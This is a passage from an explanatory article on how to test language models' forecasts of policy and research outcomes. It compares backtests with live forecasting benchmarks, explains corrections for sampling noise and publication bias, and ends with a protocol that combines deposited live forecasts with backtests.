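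Judging whether a finding carries over to a new place is hard for people too. Lee and colleagues gave three economists ten questions from each of their tasks. Where the two paired studies disagreed, the economists were right 47.2% of the time and the proprietary models 36.3%, but the sample is far too small to show that economists are better at this judgment.

### Separating forecast error from sampling noise

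Sampling noise is the easiest of these problems to correct. Let f be the forecast, θ the true effect in the study's setting, and y = θ + u the published estimate, where u is the sampling error. The squared error that a tester measures is

(f − y)² = (f − θ)² − 2(f − θ)u + u².

If the estimate is unbiased, u is zero on average. If u is also independent of the forecast, the middle term averages zero as well. The average of u² is the squared standard error, which leaves

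E[(f − y)²] = E[(f − θ)²] + SE².

On average, the measured squared error is therefore the true squared error plus the sampling variance. In the earlier example of 400 pupils, the estimated effect of tutoring had a standard error of 0.1 SD. If the true effect is 0.2 SD and a model predicts 0.3 SD, its true squared error is 0.01, but its expected measured squared error is 0.02.

Vivalt made this correction by subtracting the squared standard error from each squared forecast error. In the May window, standard errors were available for 538 questions from 19 papers. On these questions, GPT-6 Astra's MSE falls from 0.0236 to 0.0145, so sampling noise accounts for (0.0236 − 0.0145)/0.0236 = 39% of the measured error. In SD units, the root mean squared error falls from 0.154 to 0.120. (The MSE of 0.0213 for all 862 questions is the wrong starting point for this calculation, because it covers questions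 without standard errors.)

The correction subtracts the same 0.0091 from every forecaster's MSE, so it can't change their ranking, but it increases the relative differences between them. Astra's error on these questions is 43% lower than that of the mean of the other papers before the correction and 55% lower after it. After the correction, Astra's forecast is about as informative as an experiment with 4/0.0145 = 276 people, compared with 169 before.

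Both assumptions can fail. If a model has seen the published estimates, its forecasts will tend to err in the same direction as the estimates. The middle term is then negative on average, and the correction makes the model's forecasts of true effects look more accurate than they are. The estimates may also be biased. A randomised trial avoids most bias if few participants drop out, but the studies of phone bans and sugary drinks in Vivalt's sample assume that places with and without the policy would otherwise have followed the same trend. If that assumption is wrong, subtracting the sampling variance does not remove the resulting bias.

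The standard error also leaves out variation from researchers' choices about how to analyse their data. SCORE, a research programme funded by the US Defense Department, had at least five independent analysts reanalyse the data behind each of 100 social science papers. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 74% of the reanalyses reached the same conclusion as the original paper, but only 34% came within 0.05 SD of its result. Astra's median error in Vivalt's test was 0.053 SD, so for many questions its prediction may be no further from the published result than another competent analyst's estimate would be. Analysts would probably differ less on Vivalt's studies, since a detailed plan leaves them fewer choices.

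### Missing results and exaggerated ones

Testers can't score a prediction about a planned outcome that the researchers never report. Most of Vivalt's questions had no matching result in the papers. Many of these gaps are probably harmless, because language models wrote the questions, some of them about subgroups that the researchers may never have meant to analyse. But researchers may leave out an outcome because they found no effect on it. If a model predicts large effects on ten outcomes and the paper reports only the four where the effects were large, the score leaves out the model's six wrong predictions.

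Selection can also exaggerate the effects that do appear. Suppose tutoring has a true effect of 0.1 SD, many teams test it with a standard error of 0.08 SD, and only teams with a significant positive result publish. A team then needs an estimate above 1.96 × 0.08 = 0.157 SD. About 24% of the teams would get one, and their published estimates would average 0.20 SD, twice the true effect. Here is how two forecasters would score:

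| Forecast | True squared error | MSE against published estimates | MSE after subtracting SE² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 SD | 0 | 0.0123 | 0.0059 |
| 0.20 SD | 0.01 | 0.0015 | −0.0049 |

The forecaster who predicts tutoring's true effect exactly has eight times the measured error of the one who predicts twice that effect. The sampling-variance correction doesn't help, because it assumes unbiased estimates. A squared error can't be negative, so the −0.0049 is a sign that this assumption has failed.

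Vivalt suggests that there may be less selective reporting in the sample because most of its studies are randomised trials. A public plan should also help, since readers can see which planned outcomes are missing. Neither safeguard accounts for studies whose authors never write a paper, because Vivalt's sample includes only studies with public results.

### How often published findings replicate

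Replications give some idea of how unreliable published estimates can be. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), part of SCORE, reports attempts to replicate 274 positive findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The papers came from 54 journals in fields such as economics, education, political science and psychology. Some teams collected new data, and others used existing data that the original authors had not analysed. Most replications were large, and the median one had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the size originally reported.

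The replications found a significant effect in the original direction for 49.3% of papers (95% confidence interval: 43.8% to 54.7%). The rate was 42.5% for the 24 economics papers and 63.1% for the 13 education papers, but differences this large between fields could easily be due to chance. The rate also depended on how success was defined, ranging from 28.6% to 74.8% across 13 criteria.

Effect sizes matter more for a backtest. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. In an experiment with two equal groups, these would be effects of about 0.52 and 0.20 SD. A model that perfectly predicted the original estimates would have greatly overestimated the effects most replication teams found.

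This doesn't mean that half of the findings were false. Tyner and colleagues replicated only positive findings, which are more likely than others to have benefited from luck, so we should expect some decline. Replications also differ from the originals. If a 2009 study of American politics asked people about President Obama, a team repeating it years later has to decide whether to ask about Obama again or about the current president. A smaller effect may mean that the original estimate was exaggerated, or that the effect was real but doesn't carry over to the new setting.

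Vivalt's studies may hold up better than those in SCORE because they are recent, have public plans and are mostly randomised, while SCORE covered quantitative research of any kind from before 2019. The SCORE results are therefore a reason for caution about published estimates, but they aren't suitable as a correction factor for newer trials.

### Using predictions to choose what to replicate

A large gap between a predicted effect and a published one could help researchers decide which findings to check. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) proposes routinely simulating published experiments and prioritizing those that look fragile for replication. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's predictions can identify effects that need replication, using their archives of survey experiments and megastudies.

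GPT-4 tends to predict effects about twice as large as they should be, which can hide exaggeration in published estimates. Suppose an experiment has a true effect of 0.1 SD, but the published estimate is 0.2 SD and GPT-4 also predicts 0.2 SD. The estimate looks sound because the prediction matches it. Multiplying the prediction by 0.56, the correction Hewitt and colleagues used, gives 0.11 SD and makes the estimate look suspiciously large. Researchers would therefore need to correct a model's predictions before using them to find exaggerated effects.

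There is little evidence on how well this works. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) used simulated participants to identify which findings from 14 studies had replicated. The best model had an F1 score of 77%. If half of the findings replicated, answering "it replicates" every time would give an F1 of 67%. The improvement over that may be small, and 14 studies are too few to measure it well. The training data may also have covered the original studies and their replications.

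In SCORE, two groups of human forecasters predicted whether findings would replicate and were right 76% and 78% of the time on their best measures, according to the Center for Open Science, but none of three automated systems was consistently accurate. Those systems were developed for a programme that began in 2019, so their results are weak evidence about current models. The SCORE replications could provide a much better test for models with cutoffs before April 2026, if testers check that the result of each replication wasn't public before the model's cutoff.

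### Learning the habits of the literature

A model can score well by learning what papers usually report. For a subsample of 200 papers, Tyner and colleagues estimated that 2,747 of 3,066 results (90%) were significant. A forecaster who always predicted a significant result would be right about nine times out of ten without knowing anything about the topics. Language models show signs of favoring significant results. They rarely predicted the null results in EconCausal, and *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* cites earlier work in which simulated participants produced significant effects where the original studies had found none.

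Knowing the literature is also a legitimate skill, which makes the two hard to separate. Lee and colleagues asked 19 models to predict 273 findings from the treatment and outcome alone, and the models were right 68.0% of the time on average, rising to 73.6% when the setting was also described. Most of the accuracy therefore came from general expectations about the treatment and outcome. Some of these expectations are sound economics, since a subsidy for insurance will increase take-up almost anywhere. Others may reflect which results journals tend to publish, but correct predictions count the same in either case.

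Simple cues in the wording don't seem to explain the models' accuracy. A basic statistical model using only word frequencies got 46.5% of EconCausal's economics questions right, compared with 69.0% for the language models. But always answering "positive" would have scored higher than the word-frequency model, so that model was a weak baseline.

Bradley Love, one of the researchers behind BrainBench, suggested in Times Higher Education's *AI better at predicting scientific results than humans* that "a great deal of science is not truly novel" and follows patterns already in the literature. If so, a high average score may come mostly from unsurprising studies. The article also mentions the risk that scientists will drop studies when a model's prediction differs from their own. Dropping them would be a serious mistake, because those studies could reveal where the literature is wrong.

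Testers could look for learned exaggeration by asking a model to forecast both the estimate in the original paper and the estimate from a large replication. A model that accounts for selection should predict a smaller effect for the replication. If it predicts the same effect for both, its accuracy on published papers is a poor guide to its accuracy about true effects.

### Politically disputed policies

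Vivalt's sample contains few of the policies that divide political parties. Governments rarely let researchers assign minimum wages, tax rates or immigration rules by lottery, so most evidence on them comes from comparing places or periods. Nearly all of Vivalt's studies are randomised trials, and the two exceptions, on phone bans and sugary drinks, supply 49 of the 1,459 questions. Of those, GPT-6 Astra forecast only the 14 about sugary drinks, because the phone-ban results came out before May.

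Some of the randomised studies have political subjects, but they often answer a different question from the one in dispute. For example, one survey experiment examines public demand for breaking up big firms. A correct forecast of its results would show that a model can predict opinions about antitrust policy, but not that it can predict what would happen to prices if a government broke up the firms. Astra's low average error is therefore very weak evidence of how well it would forecast the effects of a contested reform.

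The closest evidence comes from *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026). Lee, Yun and colleagues asked four language models what result a supporter of government intervention and a supporter of free markets would each expect for every finding in EconCausal, without showing the models the results. They counted a finding as contested if the majority answers for the two sides differed, as they did for 1,056 findings, about a tenth of the total. Two economics professors reviewed a sample of 126 classifications. One accepted 94% of them and the other 98%.

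All 20 models tested were less accurate on contested findings than on the rest. Proprietary models averaged 60.8% on contested findings and 74.5% on the rest, while open-weight models averaged 51.7% and 63.8%. Part of the difference may come from the models' trouble with null and mixed results. In 178 of the contested cases, the published result matched neither side's expectation. The reported averages imply that the proprietary models got only about 21% of these right, compared with 69% of the other 878 contested cases.

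The models also did better when the published result favoured intervention. Proprietary models were right on 72.5% of those findings and 64.1% of those that favoured markets. The gap was 14.2 percentage points for open-weight models. Across subjects, the gap was largest in healthcare (20.2 points) and close to zero in trade (1.0 point). Seventeen of the 20 models had a gap in this direction. The other three, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, did slightly better on findings that favoured markets, so the pattern may be fading in newer models.

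Lee and colleagues checked whether the market-favouring findings were simply harder. They matched 352 findings on each side by topic and by difficulty, as rated by another language model, and the average gap across all 20 models shrank only from 10.5 to 9.5 points.

A forecaster with no political preference could produce a gap of this kind. Of the 878 findings that matched one side, 57.7% favoured intervention. A forecaster who randomly chose the pro-intervention answer 57.7% of the time would get 57.7% of the pro-intervention findings right and 42.3% of the others, a gap of 15 points. When the models chose one side's answer, they chose the pro-intervention one 59.5% of the time, close to its share of the published results. They may therefore have mostly learned what economists tend to report. Matching the findings by difficulty doesn't rule this out, because the models would still favour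 the more commonly reported answer in the matched sample.

Those expectations could still be wrong. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the published results may be skewed by which questions economists study and which findings get into print. If the literature leans one way on a disputed policy, a model that leans the same way will score higher when tested against published papers.

Their study is also not a backtest, since most of the papers could have been in the models' training data. No study appears to have used only post-cutoff results to compare the accuracy of effect-size forecasts on contested and uncontested policies, so it is unknown whether the accuracy Vivalt found extends to the policies people argue about most.

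## Backtests compared with forecasts made before the results exist

Publishing a study's result doesn't change a language model that has fixed parameters and no search tools. The model draws its forecast from a probability distribution that depends only on its parameters, prompt and settings. If these are the same the day before and the day after publication, so are the distribution and the forecast's expected squared error. By this argument, a forecast made the day after publication tests the model as well as one recorded the day before. An economist who has read the paper can't make an equivalent forecast, because they can't choose to forget the result.

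The argument applies to the distribution of a model's answers, not to any single answer, because answers vary between runs. When Vivalt sent identical requests twice, the two sets of forecasts had a correlation of 0.90 for GPT-5.1 and between 0.96 and 0.99 for the other five models. GPT-5.1's MSE rose from 0.0398 to 0.0437 on the second run, while Claude Fable 5's fell from 0.0323 to 0.0296. A tester could therefore improve a backtest's score by running it several times and reporting the best run. A live test doesn't allow this, because only the recorded forecasts count. Setting the number of runs in advance and averaging them avoids the problem.

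Backtests also make it easier to compare forecasters. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes testing each change to the company's forecasting system on the same 1,907 resolved questions. Each test takes hours and costs about $2,000. In a live tournament, the news and the questions change along with the system. FutureSearch's system beat the best single-model competitor by 0.010 on a scale similar to the Brier score, with a margin of error of about 0.003 on 1,810 questions. With 100 live questions, the margin would be about 0.013, too wide to confirm the same lead.

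### Where the equivalence breaks

The argument fails if a date is wrong. If the model learned a finding in training, even a forecast made the day before the journal published it would have been no better a test. Further training after the cutoff has the same effect, so Zhang and Stadie restrict their theory to models with no search tools and no later fine-tuning. In a live test, the tester only has to show that the result was not available on the day of the forecast, which is simpler than showing that it was missing from training data that only the developer can inspect.

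The prompt may also differ from what a forecaster would have received before publication. Researchers edit their registrations, and Vivalt acknowledges that the safeguards can't fully rule out plans revised in light of the results. In a live test, the tester saves the plan on the day of the forecast, so later edits can't affect it.

Testers who know the results can improve a score without intending to. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true MSE of 0.0220, and chance shifts each prompt's measured MSE by about 0.001. The lowest measured MSE among the 20 will be about 0.0201 on average, so a tester who reports only that prompt understates the model's error by more than 8%. Vivalt reduced a related risk by having the matches between questions and results reviewed without access to the forecasts. Vivalt also changed the sample after publishing the first scores, but this reduced GPT-6 Astra's lead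 over the mean of other papers, so there is no sign that the change favoured the model.

A backtest includes only studies that have finished and reported results, so a study's inclusion can itself be a clue to its outcome. When forecasts are collected before the results exist, the tester has a list of all the studies chosen at the start, so anyone can see how many never produced a result to score.

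Finally, a provider can change a hosted model's standing instructions or retire the model during the test. The software that runs searches and manages the model's work can also affect the score. FutureSearch ran GPT-5.5 with the same prompt and questions in OpenAI's software and in its own, and the score was 0.009 better in OpenAI's. A tester therefore has to keep the whole system fixed, which is easier with an open-weight model because the tester can store a copy.

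### How ForecastBench records live forecasts

Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced *ForecastBench*, a benchmark that uses only questions whose answers are unknown when forecasters submit their predictions. They wanted to rule out leakage. Because developers have a financial incentive to exaggerate their models' accuracy, they also wanted to make it harder to tune a system to a fixed set of questions.

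In its original design, the benchmark releases 1,000 questions every two weeks, and teams have 24 hours to submit forecasts. Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Others, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date, come from databases. For each database question, forecasters give probabilities for eight dates, from seven days to ten years ahead.

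A program checks for outcomes every night and calculates Brier scores. While a market question is open, the program provisionally scores each forecast against the previous day's crowd forecast. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and the crowd gives it 60%, the provisional score is (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01. The final score uses the actual outcome instead, so if the event doesn't happen, the score becomes (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

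In the first round, superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) clearly beat the best language model. The gap then narrowed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, GPT-4.5 still trailed the superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 compared with their 0.081. The institute, which runs the benchmark, projected that the best models would catch up in late 2026.

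In July 2026, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best was from Cassi AI. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41% of the time (p = 0.41). The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI submissions and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On a preliminary leaderboard that uses only database questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters.

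A p-value of 0.14 doesn't show that two forecasters are equally good, since a real difference could easily produce that value. The human forecasts also date from 2024, so the institute has to estimate how the superforecasters would have done on later questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute was comparing improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute also acknowledges that its estimate becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

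### Comparing backtests with live scores

Claims that language models match expert human forecasters appeared in backtests before they appeared in live results. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes several papers that used backtests to claim that language models beat superforecasters. It expresses distrust of them, partly because many report problems with leakage. In live tournaments on Metaculus, bots scored below professional forecasters in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and the gap was statistically significant in three. This contrast shows why claims of parity need to be confirmed with live forecasts, but it doesn't measure how much leakage inflated the backtest scores, because the backtests used different systems and questions from the tournaments.

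FutureSearch offers more direct evidence. The company reports that systems' backtest rankings track their live rankings. Its backtests use copies of web pages saved before each question resolved. The system it developed using these backtests was in first place among 163 bots in a Metaculus tournament in summer 2026. The company is reporting on its own method, but outsiders scored the tournament.

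If a backtest ranks systems in the same order as live forecasting does, that is enough for choosing between them. An agency deciding whether to rely on a forecast at all also needs to know how accurate the system is, and matching ranks don't show that the backtest measures this correctly. Suppose three systems have Brier scores of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14 in a backtest and 0.15, 0.17 and 0.19 live. The ranking is identical, but the backtest makes every system look better by 0.05.

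Zhang and Stadie's audit of GPT-5.5 doesn't show how the model's own live score would compare with its backtest score, because the live forecasts they used as a reference came from other models.

### Why event forecasts are only partial evidence

Someone can forecast events well without knowing what causes them. Suppose unemployment has been close to 4% for a year and a government introduces a hiring subsidy. A forecaster who predicts 4% again will probably be nearly right, whether the subsidy creates many jobs or none. To forecast the subsidy's effect, the forecaster must also estimate what unemployment would have been without it.

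Market questions on ForecastBench come with a price that already combines many people's judgments. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters on the benchmark as of August 11. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price they were given. None beat it by more than luck could explain across so many tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. A forecaster can therefore do very well on these questions by staying near the price, but an unfinished experiment on tutoring usually has no market price to follow.

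The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the database questions may favour AI systems because they reward looking up data and working out base rates. Some live questions, such as those *AIA Forecaster* (2025) cites about chess players' ratings and podcast rankings, have little to do with policy. Paleka and colleagues found little evidence that doing well on current forecasting benchmarks carries over to other kinds of forecasts.

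Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents forecasts from three AI systems alongside those of experts and the Metaculus community, and tracks which questions have resolved. It is a useful live record on contested subjects, but correctly forecasting whether a political event will happen doesn't show that a model can estimate the effects of a policy, such as a law's effect on wages or crime.

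Scores on live event forecasts show that language models can predict accurately when leakage is impossible. This makes it more plausible that their success in research backtests reflects skill, but the scores don't measure how large their errors on treatment effects would be.

### What people's live forecasts of research show

On the Social Science Prediction Platform, researchers post a survey describing their study and ask people to predict its main outcomes, usually treatment effects. Forecasters don't see each other's answers, because the platform's team worries that seeing them could bias predictions. The platform also pays a panel of forecasters so that each survey gets enough responses. It has collected 76,313 predictions on 150 studies.

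Researchers post forecasting surveys at different stages of a study. For *Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes*, Franzoni and Stanaj (2026) registered a randomised trial in December 2025 and posted their survey in February 2026. The trial was due to run until mid-March, so nobody could yet know its final results. Another survey, on whether an AI assistant's memory of its user affects the user's beliefs, was open until November 14, 2026, after the researchers had recruited 1,000 participants. Forecasters couldn't look up the result, but the researchers may already have had the data. A journal can exclude this possibility by asking for forecasts earlier. The *Journal of Development Economics* encourages researchers whose studies it accepts before the results are known to post them on the platform before outcome data are available.

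The first 100 projects drew 53,298 forecasts. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that academics were more accurate than other forecasters, but expertise in a study's field did not help. Members of a panel of motivated repeat forecasters were also more accurate. People who were accurate on one study tended to be accurate on others, so the researchers could identify a group of superforecasters.

More confident forecasters were less accurate on average. In posts about the paper, Vivalt attributed this to some people being consistently overconfident. Among each person's own forecasts, the more confident ones were slightly more accurate. Someone using these forecasts therefore has reason to be wary of the most confident people in a group, but can give slightly more weight to the forecasts each person is most confident in.

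The tendency to overestimate effects appears in individual studies. In *How can you use the Social Science Prediction Platform for development papers?* (2025), McKenzie and Miguel describe trials of programmes to reduce irregular migration from The Gambia and of housing subsidies for refugees in Jordan. Effects in both cases were typically smaller than people had predicted. Because the forecasts were on record, nobody could later dismiss the weak results as obvious.

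Vivalt advises people who use such forecasts to shrink them by about half, close to the factor of 0.56 for GPT-4's simulated effects. The number of participants a study needs to detect an effect is proportional to 1/effect², so a team that expects twice the true effect will recruit only a quarter of the people it needs. DellaVigna and Vivalt show how to avoid this by shrinking forecasts and giving more weight to forecasters with a good record when combining them.

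GPT-6 Astra's forecasts may need much less correction. In Vivalt's backtest, the line of best fit between its forecasts and the results had a slope of 0.86, where 1 would mean that forecasts were the right size on average. But the people and the model forecast different studies, and only the people made their forecasts live. The evidence on forecasting treatment effects therefore consists of large backtests for models and a large live record for people. Among the studies described earlier, the closest to a live test of models is the machine-learning test by Bansal and colleagues, who ran new experiments instead of relying on published ones.

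### How far ahead a backtest looks

The HIV trial in Vivalt's sample took more than seven years from registration to results, but a model with a cutoff in late 2025 had to predict results published only a few months after its training data ended. That data could cover what had happened to the economy and to medicine since registration. Under the equivalence argument, such a backtest can substitute for a live forecast made just before publication, but not for one made when the study began.

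A model in a backtest can have much more information than someone forecasting before the study began. Researchers planned the Gambian trial when irregular migration was very high, but migration fell before the programme started, partly because of a change of government and new European asylum laws. According to McKenzie and Miguel, local experts still believed migration was much higher than it was. A model trained on later news could have taken the fall into account, whereas someone forecasting at the design stage would have had to predict it.

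Accuracy over a few months is also a poor guide to accuracy over longer periods. FutureSearch ran Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort in its own software and in Anthropic's. The two versions tied on questions 30 days ahead, but at 60 days the version in Anthropic's software did worse, with a Brier score of 0.154 compared with about 0.144. If a difference can appear between one month and two, a six-month test can't establish how accurate a model will be over ten years.

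Effects also change over time. In a study in which Americans received $1,000 a month for three years, Vivalt and colleagues found that the money improved well-being in the first year but not significantly after that. Its negative effect on employment grew until near the end. A model could predict the first-year results well and still be badly wrong about the third year.

Old trials can provide post-cutoff results if researchers publish new findings from them, such as a ten-year follow-up in 2026, even though the programme ended long ago. Bernard used trials to collect forecasts of both short-run and long-run effects, and reported on Manifund's *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects* page that experienced forecasters did better than academics at both. Testers could give a model the early results and ask how the effect changed. This would test how well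 the model predicts whether effects fade or grow, but its training data would still cover the events of those ten years.

Newer models have a shorter window of results published after their training cutoff, as Vivalt's test showed. An older model has a longer window, but by the time it covers ten years, nobody will be using the model. Live testing doesn't shorten the wait either. ForecastBench started in 2024, so its first three-year forecasts can't resolve until 2027 and its first ten-year forecasts until 2034.

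### A protocol that combines both

A tester could use live forecasts to check whether a backtest works, then use the backtest when waiting for results is impractical. The tester first fixes everything that could affect the score: the model version, prompt, settings, number of runs, method of writing questions, scoring rule and simple benchmarks. The tester then publishes these choices with a date, along with a rule for handling outcomes that researchers report differently or not at all.

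The tester then selects unfinished studies by a rule, for example every trial in a registry that has a detailed plan and is due to finish collecting data within the next 18 months. Because the rule uses planned end dates, a study's selection doesn't depend on whether its results have arrived. The tester saves the current version of each plan, has the model forecast the outcomes, and deposits the forecasts with an independent archive. The forecasts stay sealed until the results are out so that they can't influence the researchers. Publishing a digital fingerprint of the file would let others detect any later change.

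Depositing forecasts for about 60 studies would be a reasonable start. DellaVigna and Vivalt had results for 66 of their 100 projects, and at that rate about 40 of the 60 could be scored. Posting the same questions on the Social Science Prediction Platform would also provide human forecasts, which Vivalt's backtest lacked, as long as participants don't consult a language model.

On the day of the deposit, the tester runs the same protocol as a backtest on studies whose results came out between the training cutoff and that day. Once the deposited studies report, the tester forecasts them again in two ways:

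| Forecast | Questions | What a gap from the deposited forecast would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Deposited before the results | From the saved plan | |
| Repeated after the results | Same questions and saved plan | The hosted model or its software has changed |
| Rebuilt as a backtest | Written afresh from the current registration | Revised plans or new questions have changed the score |

The two later forecasts concern the same studies and come from the same frozen model, which can't have learned the results in training. Differences in difficulty between studies therefore don't affect the comparison. Using the same studies also makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose the MSE varies between studies with a standard deviation of 0.03. Comparing 40 deposited studies with 40 different ones gives a standard error of 0.03 × √(2/40) = 0.0067, almost a third of Astra's MSE in Vivalt's test.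 Scoring the same 40 studies both ways reduces the standard error to 0.0021 if the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.9.

The comparison with studies that had already reported on the day of the deposit is less precise, but it is still needed because only it could reveal results in the training data. If the model does much better on those earlier studies, wrong dates or an inaccurate cutoff may have let their results in. The earlier studies may also have been easier, or closer to the period the model's training data covers best. Comparing the model with simple benchmarks on each set would help show whether difficulty explains the gap, and testing an older model would help separate leakage from recency.

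Testers who want to allow web search could save every page the model reads while it makes the deposited forecasts. A later model could then use those pages in a backtest without seeing anything written after the deposit. The later model might search for pages that the first model never opened, so a broader collection, like the one FutureSearch uses for events, would be better.

Close agreement between the scores would support using the same procedure to backtest future models, at least on similar studies over similar periods. It wouldn't show that the next model's training data is free of leaked results, because a new developer or a later cutoff brings a new risk of leaks. Testers would need to recheck the dates for each model and periodically deposit new forecasts. Some of these should cover follow-ups planned for five or ten years later, because a backtest on the first few months of results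 after a model's cutoff can't test how well it forecasts that far ahead.
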